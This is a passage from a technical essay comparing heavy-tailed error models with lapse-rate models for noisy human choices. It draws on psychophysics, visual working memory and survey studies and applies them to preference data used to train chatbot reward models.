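With these settings, the Cauchy curve and the lapse rate predict the same error rate at gaps of 2 and 10, so a researcher with data only at those gaps couldn't tell them apart. At a gap of 5, Cauchy errors predict more mistakes. Beyond 10, the lapse rate predicts more, because its error rate stays at 2.5% while the Cauchy error rate keeps halving with each doubling of the gap. A large enough gap therefore removes practically all error under heavy tails, but errors from lapses remain however large the gap is.

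A lapse rate is a good fit for misclicks, but heavy tails fit skim-reading better, because a rater who skims may miss that an answer gives the wrong storage time for rice but will probably still notice that an answer is in the wrong language.

A robit curve with $\nu = 7$ closely resembles the logistic curve but has a heavier tail. If both curves have an error rate of 11.9% at a gap of 2, the robit error rate at a gap of 10 is 0.018%, four times the logistic rate.

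### The pull of a contrary choice

For any error distribution with density $f$, the pull of a choice is $f(d)/F(d)$. For Cauchy errors,

$$\text{pull} = \frac{1}{(1+d^2)\left(\frac{\pi}{2} + \arctan d\right)}$$

When a choice strongly contradicts the model, $d$ is a large negative number. The first factor in the denominator is then close to $d^2$ and the second, $\arctan(1/|d|)$, is close to $1/|d|$, so the pull is roughly $1/|d|$. The same steps for Student-t errors give $\nu/|d|$. Under the lapse mixture, the pull of such a choice is close to $\frac{2(1-\varepsilon)}{\varepsilon}e^{-|d|}$, which falls exponentially as $|d|$ grows.

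| Value gap $d$ of the recorded choice | Boltzmann | Student-t, $\nu = 3$ | Cauchy | Lapse rate of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.881 | 0.969 | 0.431 | 0.601 |
| −5 | 0.993 | 0.548 | 0.195 | 0.107 |
| −10 | 0.99995 | 0.293 | 0.099 | 0.0008 |
| −20 | 1.000 | 0.149 | 0.050 | 0.00000004 |

Both models are redescending, meaning that a choice's pull on the fit shrinks toward zero as the choice becomes more extreme, but the pull shrinks much faster with a lapse rate. A hundred contrary choices at a gap of −10 have a combined pull of about 10 under Cauchy errors and 0.08 under the lapse rate. The lapse model's tiny pull is appropriate if the hundred choices were accidents, but if the fitted value was wrong, the Cauchy model corrects it far sooner.

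Heavy-tailed errors and a lapse rate differ more when many choices share a parameter. Suppose one answer contains $x$ more factual errors than the other and the rater dislikes each error by an amount $w$, so the gap is $wx$. The influence of a contrary choice on the estimate of $w$ is then $x$ times its pull. With $w = 1$ and $x = 10$, that influence is 10 under Boltzmann noise, 0.99 under Cauchy errors and 0.008 under the lapse rate. With $x = 100$, it is 100, 1.0 and nearly zero. Under Cauchy errors the growing $x$ and the shrinking pull cancel out, so the influence levels off near 1. *On a class of binary regression models and their robust estimation* (2025) describes Student-t curves as protection against outliers whose features lie far from the rest of the data. In this example, that protection limits an outlier's influence but does not remove it.

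The two models also change an analyst's beliefs by different amounts. If the analyst is 1,000 to 1 sure of the rater's true preference, one click on the dangerous rice answer lowers those odds to 33 to 1 under Cauchy errors and 53 to 1 under the 10% lapse rate. Under that lapse rate, one click can change the odds by a factor of at most 19, but Cauchy errors have no such limit. If the two hypotheses were a gap of 1,000 in either direction, one click would divide the odds by about 3,100 under Cauchy errors and leave the analyst 3 to 1 sure of the opposite preference.

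Heavy-tailed models are also as sensitive to starting values as other redescending methods.

### Heavy-tailed softmax

With more than two options, the robit model has no simple formula, so researchers usually simulate its probabilities. A more convenient alternative from machine learning is to change the exponential in softmax, which is the Boltzmann formula used to turn a network's scores into probabilities. *Robust Bi-Tempered Logistic Loss Based on Bregman Divergences* (Amid, Warmuth and colleagues, 2019) does this to train classifiers on data with wrong labels.

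Ordinary softmax makes the difference between two log-probabilities equal to the gap: $\log p_A - \log p_B = d$. The heavy-tailed version replaces the logarithm with a power, governed by a "temperature" $t$ above 1:

$$\frac{p_B^{\,1-t} - p_A^{\,1-t}}{t-1} = d$$

As $t$ approaches 1, this becomes the ordinary formula. At $t = 2$ it is $1/p_B - 1/p_A = d$, which gives the worse of two options a probability of 9.0% at a gap of 10. If we rescale $d$ so that the curve passes through 11.9% at a gap of 2, the probability at 10 becomes 2.7%, close to the Cauchy curve's 2.5%. At large gaps the error rate falls as $d^{-1/(t-1)}$, so $1/(t-1)$ corresponds to $\nu$. The method is called "bi-tempered" because a second temperature limits the loss from any single example.

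Researchers still use heavy-tailed curves for corrupted labels. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Sparse Softmax Regression* (2026) extends a training algorithm for many machines, some of which may send bad information, to the robit model, and describes robit as more robust to flipped labels than logit or probit. However, a constant flip rate is equivalent to the two-option lapse model, so heavy tails can only approximate it. If 1% of the records for one pair are wrong regardless of the true gap, a Cauchy curve at unit scale gives an estimated gap of 32, even when the true gap is many times larger. A logistic curve would give 4.6, so the Cauchy estimate is less distorted, but the flips still reduce the estimate of how much the rater prefers one answer.

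### Noise that changes from trial to trial

A Student-t error is a normal error whose variance changes from one trial to the next. Krueger, Bierlaire and colleagues (2020), in *Robust discrete choice models with t-distributed kernel errors*, write it in two steps:

$$q \sim \chi^2_\nu/\nu, \qquad e \sim N(0,\, 1/q)$$

Student-t noise can be generated by drawing a precision $q$, which averages 1, and then drawing normal noise with variance $1/q$, so trials with a low $q$ are noisy. With $\nu = 1$ (the Cauchy case), the noise has a standard deviation above 10 on about 8% of trials, and those trials produce about four fifths of the choice errors at a gap of 10.

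If $q$ instead takes only two values, 1 with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and 0 with probability $\varepsilon$, the result is the lapse model, with normal noise in place of logistic noise. When $q$ is 0 the variance is infinite, so the gap has no effect and the person takes either option half the time. *Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration* also describes inattention as the limit of infinite variance, although it favours another explanation for the lapses in its rat data. Unlike the lapse model, which allows only full attention or none, a Student-t model allows every degree of carelessness. Its precision never reaches zero, so a wide enough gap can overcome the noise on any trial.

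The method of Krueger and colleagues estimates a precision $q$ for each choice and gives choices with a low $q$ less weight when it updates the values. The lapse model similarly discounts a choice by the probability that it was a lapse.

Krueger and colleagues tried the model on trips that Londoners reported in a travel survey between 2012 and 2015. The training data covered 9,658 trips by 4,000 people, who could walk, cycle, take public transport or drive. Robit raised the log-likelihood from probit's −8,295.6 to −8,099.7, a large improvement for one extra parameter. The estimated $\nu$ was 2.23, which implies much heavier tails than a normal distribution has. On 1,000 trips by other people, the log-likelihood rose only from −962.0 to −955.6. Robit therefore raised the typical probability of the choice people made by 2% on the training trips and by 0.6% on the new ones.

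A more flexible version gave each comparison with driving its own $\nu$. The estimates were 18.5 for public transport, 4.7 for walking and 1.2 for cycling, so the errors for cycling were close to Cauchy. Krueger and colleagues expected outliers from misreporting, misclassification and "aberrant" behaviour, in which they include behaviour whose causes the analyst can't see. The last of these seems the likeliest for the cyclists, since cycling across London is usually a deliberate choice. The model predicted cycling from travel time, sex and season but had no data on who owned a bicycle or enjoyed riding one, so a committed cyclist with a fast train nearby would produce a very large error.

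Heavy tails still had an advantage when the models allowed people to differ in how much they minded travel time and unreliable traffic. Robit did better than probit on the new trips, scoring −1,028.1 against −1,055.3, though both did worse there than the simpler models. Travellers would pay an estimated average of £19.26 to save an hour in a vehicle under probit and £22.14 under robit, but the uncertainty ranges overlap so much that the difference may be chance.

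The effect was clearer in simulated data, where the right answer is known. Krueger and colleagues generated 10,000 choices with $\nu = 2$ and estimated how strongly demand for an option responds to a change in one of its attributes. The true figure was 1.68. Robit estimated 1.70 and probit 1.60, so ignoring the heavy tails understated the response.

### Guessing or imprecise memory?

Psychologists have argued for years over the same two models of visual working memory, the ability to keep a few things in mind just after seeing them. Their experiments are a good test case because they record the size of each error.

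Zhang and Luck (2008), in *Discrete fixed-resolution representations in visual working memory*, showed people several coloured squares for a tenth of a second. After a 0.9-second blank screen, a marker indicated one of the squares, and people clicked its colour on a wheel. Errors could range from 0 to 180 degrees. Zhang and Luck fitted the answers with a mixture of a bell-shaped cluster around the true colour, for squares the person remembered, and a flat spread over the whole wheel, for guesses. The share of guesses is a lapse rate.

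People remembered the marked square 84% of the time when there were three squares and 41% of the time when there were six, which corresponds to about 2.5 remembered squares in both cases. When they remembered it, their errors had a standard deviation of 20.8 degrees with three squares and 23.3 degrees with six, and the difference was not significant. Zhang and Luck concluded that memory has a small number of slots, each with a fixed precision, and that people know nothing about whatever doesn't get a slot. They also tested a model in which people remember every square, but less precisely when there are more, and it could not fit the data.

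A second experiment gave more detailed support for the slot model. Memories became less precise as the number of squares rose from one to three. From three to six, precision stayed the same while guessing increased sharply. Zhang and Luck explained this by proposing that several free slots can store copies of the same square, which the person then averages.

The model that Zhang and Luck rejected gave every square in a display the same precision. In 2012, van den Berg and colleagues proposed a variable-precision model, in which people store every square but the precision varies between squares and between trials, following a gamma distribution. If errors on a straight line are normal at any given precision, gamma-distributed precision gives them the Student-t distribution of the robit model overall. On a colour wheel, errors from a very poor memory wrap all the way round, so the answers look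 like guesses. If the noise has a standard deviation of 150 degrees, for example, the true colour is only about 14% more likely as an answer than the opposite colour.

Van den Berg and colleagues showed that their model, which includes no guessing, reproduces the rise in guessing that Zhang and Luck had measured. They called the measured guesses "apparent guesses". *No Evidence for an Item Limit in Change Detection* describes this result and applies the same analysis to a task in which people judge whether a display has changed. The fitted guessing rate was again above zero for every number of items, so a positive rate in a mixture model is weak evidence that anyone guessed.

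The variable-precision account also has to explain why precision varies. *Variability in the quality of visual working memory* (2012) found that precision varies a great deal within one person and that changes in attention or arousal over time don't explain it. The paper suggests that each memory decays at random, independently of the others. A person's errors could therefore have a heavy tail even if their attention never wavered.

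Defenders of slot models looked for items about which people remembered nothing. Adam and colleagues (2017) let people report all six squares in any order, and people started with those they remembered best. From the fourth answer on, the errors were statistically indistinguishable from a flat distribution. But a flat distribution is hard to tell from a very wide one, and Adam and colleagues calculated that it would take "over 900 million trials" to separate guessing from low-precision memory in this task. Lockhart and Emrich (2025) quote this figure in arguing against them in *Low-priority items are held in visual working memory*.

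*Little Support for Discrete Item Limits in Visual Working Memory* (Oberauer, 2022) reports four experiments of the same kind with about 24 people in each, two of them exact replications. In all four, the group's answers clustered around the true colour even at the sixth report. But for between 10 and 15 people in each experiment, a pure guessing model fit the sixth report better, although a second analysis that pooled information across people left their classification much less certain. Oberauer suggests that some people choose to guess when their memory is weak. If so, a real lapse can start as a very noisy trial on which the person gives up.

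Lockhart and Emrich gave 31 participants an easier task. Participants saw three coloured shapes and knew in advance how likely each was to be tested. On most trials, they then chose between the tested shape's true colour and one 15 to 60 degrees away. They did better than chance even on shapes with only a 10% probability of being tested, which Lockhart and Emrich take as evidence of weak memories. This result rules out pure guessing about those shapes but not a mixture, because someone who remembers the shape well on a few trials and guesses on the rest would also beat chance.

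Recognition tests have not settled the matter either. *Zooming in on what counts as core and auxiliary* contrasts influential results by Rouder and colleagues, which favoured all-or-none memory, with a newer test by Winiger and colleagues, which favoured graded memory. Winiger and colleagues encouraged people to favour one response and checked whether this shifted their low-confidence judgements, as it should if those judgements rest on weak evidence.

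Variable precision and guessing can occur together, so the cleanest comparison tests models with and without each. Huang (2025), in *Comprehensive exploration of visual working memory mechanisms using large-scale behavioral experiment*, made such a comparison with 40 million answers to 10,000 patterns of four colours. The best of eight standard models combined variable precision, a fixed capacity and some answers that reported the wrong square's colour. Huang then built a larger model, with 57 parameters, that included both low-precision memories and random guesses. It fitted better than a neural network with 30,796 parameters. The largest dataset in the dispute therefore supports combining variable precision with guessing.

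### What data would separate the two?

A preference record contains much less information than a click on a colour wheel, because it shows that the person picked the worse answer but not by how much they misjudged it. If the gap in value between each pair of options is a free parameter, a heavy-tailed model and a lapse model can each fit any error rate within their range. For example, a Cauchy curve at unit scale with a gap of about 23 fits the 1.4% rate of dominated choices in the experiment by Loomes and colleagues as well as a lapse rate does.

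The most direct test uses many choices between options with large gaps in value, where the gaps are measured independently of the choices. A researcher could offer the same person £1 against £2, then £1 against £20, and so on, and see whether the error rate levels off or keeps falling. The exact sums don't matter much, as long as the gap clearly grows. At a gap of 20 in the matched curves, telling an error rate of 1.3% from one of 2.5% with reasonable confidence takes roughly 800 to 1,000 choices. If the researcher pools people to collect that many, a mixture of careful and careless raters can also change the shape of the curve. A falling error rate could also mean that people lapse less when more is at stake.

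Chains of comparisons offer another test, because the gaps along a chain add up. If each link has odds of 148 to 1, then across two links Boltzmann noise predicts odds of about 22,000 to 1 between the ends, Cauchy errors predict 298 to 1, and a lapse rate of 1% predicts 199 to 1. Across ten links, Cauchy errors predict about 1,500 to 1, while the lapse rate still predicts 199 to 1. In 2,000 comparisons of the ends of the ten-link chain, we would therefore expect one or two errors under the Cauchy model and about ten under the lapse rate. Each link would also need thousands of comparisons.

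Researchers could also ask people for more than a choice. Lockhart and Emrich mixed graded answers with forced choices in one session, and Oberauer had people use a different mouse button when they were guessing. Raters of chatbot answers could do the same, with a slider for graded ratings and a separate button for guesses.

Few studies of choice have been designed to tell heavy-tailed errors from a lapse rate. When Krueger and colleagues reviewed the field, they knew of only three earlier studies that built robust choice models from heavy-tailed errors. They compared robit with probit but did not include a probit model with a lapse rate, so the London trips show that thin tails fit badly but not which of the two remedies fits better. Votes on chatbots are even less suited to this comparison because so many of them are close. In the Arena votes between the two sizes of Llama 3, the average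 gap was about 0.6, and at that gap the two remedies predict nearly the same choices.

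## How often do lapses occur, and how well can their rate be estimated?

Close votes are also almost useless for measuring how often people lapse, because a noisier rater and a more careless one answer them in the same way. For example, suppose one rater never lapses and has a rationality parameter β of 1, while another is slightly sharper, with β at 1.13, but clicks at random 10% of the time. The table shows how often each picks the better answer. The difference in value is in fixed units here, to keep it separate from β.

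| Difference in value | β = 1, no lapses | β = 1.13, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62.2% | 62.4% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 73.0% |
| 2 | 88.1% | 86.5% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 94.7% |
| 10 | 99.995% | 95.0% |

A researcher would need about 470,000 answers to tell these raters apart at a difference of 0.5, and would also have to know β in advance, because a tiny change in β would explain the same answers without any lapses. Two hundred answers are usually enough at a difference of 5, because the first rater gets one or two wrong and the second about eleven.

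A lapse rate therefore has to come from questions so easy that ordinary noise would hardly ever produce a wrong answer.

### Catch trials, dominated options and attention checks

Perception researchers use catch trials, in which they show a stimulus that nobody who is paying attention should miss, and count the errors. *Psychophysical measurements in children* explains that individual lapses can't be identified from the answers, because a wrong answer looks the same whatever caused it. Lapses can only be detected from the total number of errors. Someone who lapses on 5% of trials, and then guesses between two answers, will score at most 97.5% however clear the stimulus is.

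Counting errors on catch trials gives a poor estimate of the lapse rate when there are few trials. In *Psychophysics with children*, each participant had 16 catch trials. Most made no errors, and the rest generally made one or two. One error implies a lapse rate of 12.5% and two imply 25%, so no estimate between those values is possible. Someone who lapses 10% of the time has a 44% chance of getting all 16 right, and a perfect score is compatible with any lapse rate up to about 34% at the usual 95% confidence.

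Trained adults seem to lapse less. *The psychometric function I* (Wichmann and Hill, 2000) mentions that in one author's regular fits to visual detection and discrimination data, the estimated error rate on very easy trials ranges from 0 to 5%, even for a single observer. With two possible answers, that is a lapse rate ε of 0 to 10%.

An error on an easy trial may also occur without a lapse, because the trial was not easy enough or, as *Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration* adds, because the weight the subject gives to the evidence drifted during the session.

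Economists' easy questions are choices in which one option dominates the other. The 1.4% rate of dominated choices given earlier, which implies a lapse rate of 2.8%, comes from a lottery experiment that Loomes and Sugden published in 1998. These questions were easy because the better lottery was obvious, even though the difference in expected value was mostly smaller than in the other questions. *Modelling Noise and Imprecision in Individual Decisions* (Loomes, Pinto-Prades and colleagues, 2010) explains that the better lottery usually just had a 0.05 higher chance of the best prize and a 0.05 lower chance of the worst.

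That makes dominated options good for detecting misclicks, but they may miss lapses that happen only on hard questions. Prospect theory, for example, assumes that people edit out obviously dominated options before weighing up the rest. Someone who does this never reaches the arithmetic, where they might have got bored and picked at random. The 2.8% then underestimates the lapse rate on harder questions in the same session.

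Survey researchers often use an instructed-response item, a question that tells people which answer to tick. With five possible answers, a person who clicks at random passes one time in five, so if 8% of respondents fail, about 10% were clicking at random. But the item tests attention at only one moment. Someone can notice the odd instruction and then skim the next comparison, or miss the instruction during a brief lapse and answer everything else with care. Software that fills in surveys can also follow instructions, so a pass doesn't prove that a person was there. A language model that gives the same answer each time a question is repeated would look unusually careful.

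### Asking the same question twice

A repeated question is easier to set, because the researcher doesn't need to know the right answer. The best recent data come from conjoint surveys, in which people choose between two invented products, candidates or policies that differ in several ways.

In *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments*, Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues (2026) reran eight published conjoint surveys from political science with 3,289 people. The topics included housing developments, climate agreements and political candidates. Each person chose between two options five times, then saw the first pair again with left and right swapped. On average, people made the same choice 77% of the time, with a range of 73.0% to 80.7% across surveys. Choosing at random would give 50%. None of the 9,472 respondents across all the team's surveys reported noticing a repeat.

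To turn this into a flip rate $f$, Clayton and colleagues assume that each person has a definite preference and that the two answers go wrong independently. The chance of a reversal is then $2f(1-f)$, as in the lottery example earlier. If $R$ is the agreement rate, this gives

$$f = \frac{1-\sqrt{1-2(1-R)}}{2}$$

An agreement rate of 75% gives a flip rate of about 15%, which equals a lapse rate of 29%.

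It seems unlikely that people ignored the options in nearly a third of their choices, especially since the team had already dropped everyone who failed an attention check. Boltzmann noise can produce the same 75% with no lapses if every pair has a value gap of 1.76, or if half the pairs are exact ties and the other half are so easy that nobody errs. Clayton and colleagues note that one could instead model the errors as noise in the values, and that some versions of this are equivalent to their own model.

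One of their findings does favour errors that don't depend on the gap. If ordinary noise caused the reversals, people should reverse themselves less when the options are further apart, but the team varied how different the two options were and found no systematic effect in realistic surveys. This is some evidence against Boltzmann noise, because most American voters presumably find it easier to choose between an extreme Democrat and an extreme Republican than between two moderates. The evidence is weaker when the options are things like housing developments, because two very different buildings can be equally attractive if each is better in some respects.

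A comparison with ordinary survey questions suggests that a fixed rate of random clicks doesn't explain the reversals. The same people chose between candidates and answered simple questions about party and policy, then did both again about a week later. They gave the same answer to 79.5% of the candidate choices, but to between 86.7% and 97.4% of the simple questions. Random clicks at a fixed rate should have made answers equally inconsistent in both formats. Either the candidate choices were often close calls, or people gave up more readily when they had several things to compare.

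Consistency varies with attention and age. In one of the team's smaller surveys, people who passed an attention check repeated 81% of their choices a week later, and people who failed it repeated 69%. In another, respondents aged 55 and over repeated 86% of their choices within the same session, against 66% for those aged 18 to 24. The formula converts the figures for the two age groups into flip rates of 8% and 22%, so a single average would be far off for both.

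Studies of choices between lotteries give similar results. Loomes, Pinto-Prades and colleagues cite more than 50 years of experiments and describe reversal rates of 15% to 30% as not uncommon. In their own experiment, they asked each of nine questions six times. More repeats give a better estimate of how often a person chooses each lottery, but don't explain why the person switches.

The next table converts each result into a lapse rate on the assumption that lapses caused every error or reversal.

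| Choices | How researchers measured errors | Errors or reversals | Lapse rate if lapses caused them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained observers, vision experiments | Fitted error rate on very easy trials | 0–5% | 0–10% |
| Lotteries | Dominated option chosen | 1.4% | 2.8% |
| Lotteries | Question repeated in the same experiment | 15–30% | 16–37% |
| Ordinary survey questions | Question repeated after a week | 2.6–13.3% | 2.6–14% |
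| Conjoint surveys | Question repeated within minutes | 19–27% | 22–32% |

The repeated questions give much higher figures because they include close calls, on which an attentive person may well switch answers. The easy questions are a better guide and suggest that attentive adults lapse on a few percent of choices. This is a rough figure from a small number of tasks, none of which involved long chatbot answers.

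### Why "25% inconsistent" is not a lapse rate

Suppose someone describes a preference dataset as "25% inconsistent". This could mean several things.

It could mean that raters who saw a question twice changed their answer 25% of the time, as in the case above. A lapse rate of 29% would explain this, and so would a value gap of 1.76 without any lapses.

It could mean that two different raters disagreed on 25% of the questions. In that case there may be no errors. If 85% of people prefer short answers, the other 15% prefer long ones, and everyone always clicks what they like, two randomly chosen raters will disagree $2 \times 0.85 \times 0.15 = 25.5\%$ of the time.

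The 25% could instead be the share of labels that contradict a reward model, which depends on how good the model is. If the model scores long answers too highly, it will contradict many sensible labels.

The flip rate is 25%, and the lapse rate 50%, only if someone has established that 25% of the records are the wrong way round. The same headline number is therefore compatible with any lapse rate from zero to 50%.

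Researchers can separate taste from error by having several people answer each question twice. In the example with short and long answers, every rater gives the same answer both times, but pairs of raters disagree a quarter of the time. If instead everyone preferred short answers but 15% of the records were flipped, raters would disagree with themselves as often as with each other. Researchers still need easy questions to separate lapses from ordinary noise.

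### What one blink does to a fitted curve

Many experiments have no separate set of easy questions, so the researcher has to estimate the lapse rate from the same answers used to estimate everything else, or assume a value for it. Perception researchers have argued for more than two decades about how to do this.

Psychophysicists usually fit a curve that rises from chance to near-perfect performance as the stimulus gets stronger. They want to know its threshold, the stimulus strength at which the person reaches a set score, and its slope, which corresponds to β. As before, λ is the error rate on very easy trials, which equals half of ε in the uniform model.

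Wichmann and Hill showed how much a single lapse can affect a fit. In their example, an observer does six blocks of 50 trials, each block at a different strength, and gets the first 49 trials of the easiest block right. On the last, the observer blinks and guesses wrong. If the researcher fixes λ at zero, this one answer cuts the estimated slope from 1.045 to 0.560. If the researcher estimates λ as well, the slope barely changes, to 1.062, and the estimate of λ is 0.014.

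The reason is the same as for the rice answers. A curve that has to reach 100% can make the error more probable only by being flatter, even if it then fits the other blocks badly.

Wichmann and Hill simulated 672,000 experiments, using seven ways of spacing the stimuli, lapse rates (λ) from 0 to 0.05, and between 120 and 960 trials. When they fixed λ at zero although the simulated observer lapsed, they underestimated the slope by up to 30%. The bias was worst where the experiment included very easy stimuli. More trials didn't reduce the bias but narrowed the confidence intervals around the wrong value, so that with 960 trials the true value often lay outside the 95% interval.

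Their solution was to estimate λ from the data, but only between 0 and 0.06. They wrote that an observer with a higher rate needs "extra encouragement, or possibly replacement". They reported that, with this bound, estimates of threshold and slope were "essentially unbiased" with 480 or more trials, wherever the stimuli were placed. With 120 trials, the estimates were unreliable for some stimulus spacings.

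Wichmann and Hill found that the fitted lapse rate, λ, was a poor estimate of the true one, as Treutwein and Strasburger had found before them. Lapses are rare, and most happen on harder trials, where they cannot be told apart from ordinary errors. If an observer has a λ of 0.02 and does 480 trials spread evenly over six stimulus strengths, lapses will cause an average of only 1.6 errors at the easiest strength. Wichmann and Hill accepted the poor estimate because they fitted λ only to keep lapses from biasing the threshold and slope, and they did not claim to have measured how often people lapse.

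### Prins's failed replication

Prins (2012), in *The psychometric function*, repeated the simulations and confirmed that assuming a lapse rate of zero causes serious bias if people lapse. However, the suggested fix of freeing the lapse rate within bounds still left significant, systematic bias in both the threshold and the slope.

Prins reports in *The Psychometric Function and the Lapse Rate* that the bias was especially bad when an adaptive method chose the stimuli. An adaptive method uses a person's earlier answers to decide what to show next. One designed to find the threshold and slope may show very few easy stimuli, so the data contain hardly any information about lapses. Letting the lapse rate vary when fitting such data can make the bias worse than fixing it at the wrong value.

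The Palamedes Toolbox's *Oh, that pesky lapse rate*, a guide to the fitting software that Prins co-wrote, simulates an observer who never lapses and does 3,000 trials, 600 at each of five strengths. Even at the highest strength, the observer is right only 85% of the time. Although the true lapse rate, λ, is 0, the best fit has a λ of 0.066, and the most likely value of λ taken by itself is 0.10. The best fit compensates for these false lapses with a slope of 1.27 instead of the true 1, and a threshold of −0.29 instead of 0.

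A curve with no lapses and a curve with a λ of 0.1 are nearly identical over the range of strengths that the observer saw. They separate only above that range, where there are no data. This is the same problem as that of the two raters at the start of the section. After 3,000 trials, the range of plausible lapse rates was only slightly narrower than the one the analysis had started with.

A bound on the lapse rate can't supply the missing information, and it can also introduce bias. If the true rate is zero, any error in an estimate restricted to between 0 and 0.06 is an overestimate, which tends to make the fitted slope too steep.

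So Prins's objection is sound for experiments that concentrate on the middle of the curve. But adaptive placement can't explain the whole disagreement, because Wichmann and Hill reported no bias in large samples even when the spacing included no very easy stimuli, and Prins couldn't reproduce that result. Both sides agree that researchers should not assume a lapse rate of zero.

The same problem could easily arise in preference learning. To save money, a system might ask people only about the pairs where its predictions are least certain. Many of the answers it collects will then be choices between nearly equal options, which provide the least information about ε.

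### Fixing, sharing or measuring the rate

The simplest remedy is to fix a small lapse rate for everyone. *Developing Bayesian adaptive methods for estimating sensitivity thresholds* assumes an ε of 2%, so that nobody can score above 99%. *Fitting psychometric functions* uses 1%. In the depth perception experiment it describes, one participant could apparently see depth differences of 0.2 arcminutes but once pressed the wrong button at 5 arcminutes, 25 times the threshold. Without a lapse rate, the model gave that error a probability too small for the software to calculate, and the fit would have had to vastly overestimate the threshold. With a 1% lapse rate, the error had a probability of 0.5%, and the other answers determined the threshold.

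According to the same source, any lapse rate from 0.05% to 5% gives a very similar threshold. In Wichmann and Hill's simulations, however, a fixed λ worked only if it was within about 0.01 of the true value (0.02 in terms of ε). Because one of them had seen values of λ from 0 to 0.05 in a single observer, they concluded that no fixed value would work. The two views differ less than they seem to, because the depth experiment needed only the threshold, and a wrong lapse rate distorts the slope more than the threshold.

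Fixed lapse rates also remain popular because they are convenient. Treutwein and Strasburger (1999) complained in *Fitting the psychometric function* that researchers had rarely checked the assumptions about the curve that make quick methods efficient. A fixed rate does less damage when the aim is only to compare conditions. Prins found that tests of whether two conditions differ are very robust to a wrong lapse rate.

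Another remedy is to keep the rate free but use prior knowledge about the people. *Enhancing simulations with intra-subject variability for improved psychophysical assessments* widens the range for λ to 0–0.1, because elderly people and neurological patients may be less attentive. Kuss, Jäkel and Wichmann (2005), in *Bayesian inference for psychometric functions*, use a prior distribution rather than a hard limit. The prior gives each possible lapse rate a weight before the data are collected. Their method then draws thousands of plausible combinations of lapse rate, threshold and slope. If the data don't determine the lapse rate, the combinations spread out, showing that the slope is uncertain too, which a single best fit would not show.

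The accuracy of a prior on the lapse rate (λ) depends on the knowledge it is based on. In the Palamedes example, the prior had an average λ of 9%, although the simulated observer never lapsed, and the data were too weak to outweigh the prior. The Palamedes Toolbox guide recommends different priors for animals, young children, experienced observers and undergraduates taking part for course credit.

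Researchers can also combine data across conditions. If one person takes part in six conditions, estimating a single lapse rate for all six uses six times as many trials. This is reasonable if people lapse equally often in every condition, but less so if they are tired by the last one. A hierarchical model also combines data across people, much as Bland did with tremble rates, so that someone with few informative trials gets an estimate close to the average. This is sensible for most people, but a careless rater who has answered only a few easy questions will look more careful than they are.

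None of these methods can supply information about lapses that the data lack, so the most reliable remedy is to add easy trials. Measuring a lapse rate of 5% to within two percentage points takes about 940 of them. If 94 raters completed ten each, the results would give a good estimate of their average lapse rate but almost no information about any one rater's.

Prins developed the psi-marginal method for people who want only the threshold and slope. It chooses an easy stimulus only when that is the most efficient way to estimate either one. *Comparison of methods for quick estimation of psychometric thresholds* (Chopin, Szinte and colleagues, 2026) tested it in simulations of 60 to 120 trials, with true lapse rates between 0.5% and 3.5%. Psi-marginal and a close variant gave the best threshold estimates. With 120 trials, their estimates were 1.6 times as precise as those from the older adaptive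 method they are based on, and 3.6 times as precise as those from a fixed set of stimuli.

Chopin and colleagues acknowledge that the fixed set would have been less biased if they had estimated the lapse rate instead of fixing it at 1.75%. They fixed it because they limited how many parameters each method could estimate, and an extra one would have given the fixed set an unfair advantage. They also simulated people who answered entirely at random. In the more flexible of two analyses, which allowed performance to fall again for very strong stimuli, the fixed set produced a measurable threshold for more than half of these people. Psi-marginal did so for about 4% after 60 trials and 0.15% after 120.

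For preference data, an easy question could pair the correct answer about rice with one in a language the rater can't read. Researchers would need to mix such pairs in with ordinary ones and make them hard to recognise as tests. They should also vary how easy the pairs are, to see whether the error rate levels off as the pairs get easier, as it would with a constant lapse rate, or keeps falling, as it would with heavy-tailed errors.

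### What response times add

Most software already records how long people take to answer. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Response Time and Attention Duration in Bayesian Preference Learning*, used these times in an experiment in which 30 people compared mobile phone contracts. In one version of their model, the response time follows an exponential distribution with rate

$$\lambda_{\text{time}} = e^{c_1 |v_A - v_B| + c_2}$$

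where $c_2$ allows for people who are generally fast or slow. If $c_1$ is positive, people decide faster when the difference in value is larger. A quick choice is then evidence of a strong preference and a slow one of a close call. Jiang and colleagues report that models with response times and eye-tracking data matched people's preferences better than models with choices alone.

Response times are particularly useful when nobody knows the shape of the noise. Suppose a person picks A over B 60 times in 100. They must value A more if the noise is symmetric, but may not if it is lopsided. For example, at the moment of choice, A might seem better by 1 on 60 occasions and B better by 3 on the other 40. The average is $0.6 \times 1 - 0.4 \times 3 = -0.6$, so the person values B more although they usually pick A. We can't infer this from the choices alone, but we might from the response times,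 because the choices of B would be much faster.

This can be made exact. Let $z$ be how much better A seems at the moment of choice, and suppose that the noise averages out, so that the mean of $z$ is the true difference in value. For any distribution with a mean,

$$E[z] = \int_0^\infty \big[P(z > x) - P(z < -x)\big]\,dx$$

If larger differences always lead to faster decisions, and the relationship is the same for A and B, then $P(z > x)$ is the share of all trials on which the person picked A within some time limit, and $P(z < -x)$ is the share on which they picked B within the same limit. The researcher can therefore count the A and B choices made within each time limit. If the person picked A at least as often as B within every limit, the integral can't be negative, and the person values A at least as much as B. The researcher doesn't need to assume a logistic, normal or Cauchy distribution.

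Uniform lapses don't spoil this test as long as careless clicks on A take as long as careless clicks on B, because they then add equally to both counts. However, they distort estimates of how strong a preference is. A rater who clicks without reading is very fast, and in a model like the one for phone contracts, a fast click implies a large difference in value. Careless answers could therefore count as the most confident ones in the dataset.

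Very short response times can also help identify lapses directly. A person who compares two 200-word answers in three seconds can't have read them. But a minimum time catches only people who didn't read the answers. Someone who was looking at their phone takes too long, and people who misread the question, or who read both answers and then click the right-hand one out of habit, take about as long as anyone else.

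## What happens to inferred preferences when lapses are ignored?

Many analysts leave lapses out of the model and fit plain Boltzmann noise to whatever people clicked. Suppose a rater lapses on 10% of choices and judges two kinds of pair many times over. In one kind, a safe answer competes with a dangerous one, and the true value gap is 6. In the other, the answers differ only in that one is friendlier, and the gap is 1. The rater picks the safe answer 94.8% of the time and the friendlier answer 70.8% of the time. A Boltzmann fit takes the log-odds of these frequencies:

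$$\log\frac{0.948}{0.052} = 2.90, \qquad \log\frac{0.708}{0.292} = 0.89$$

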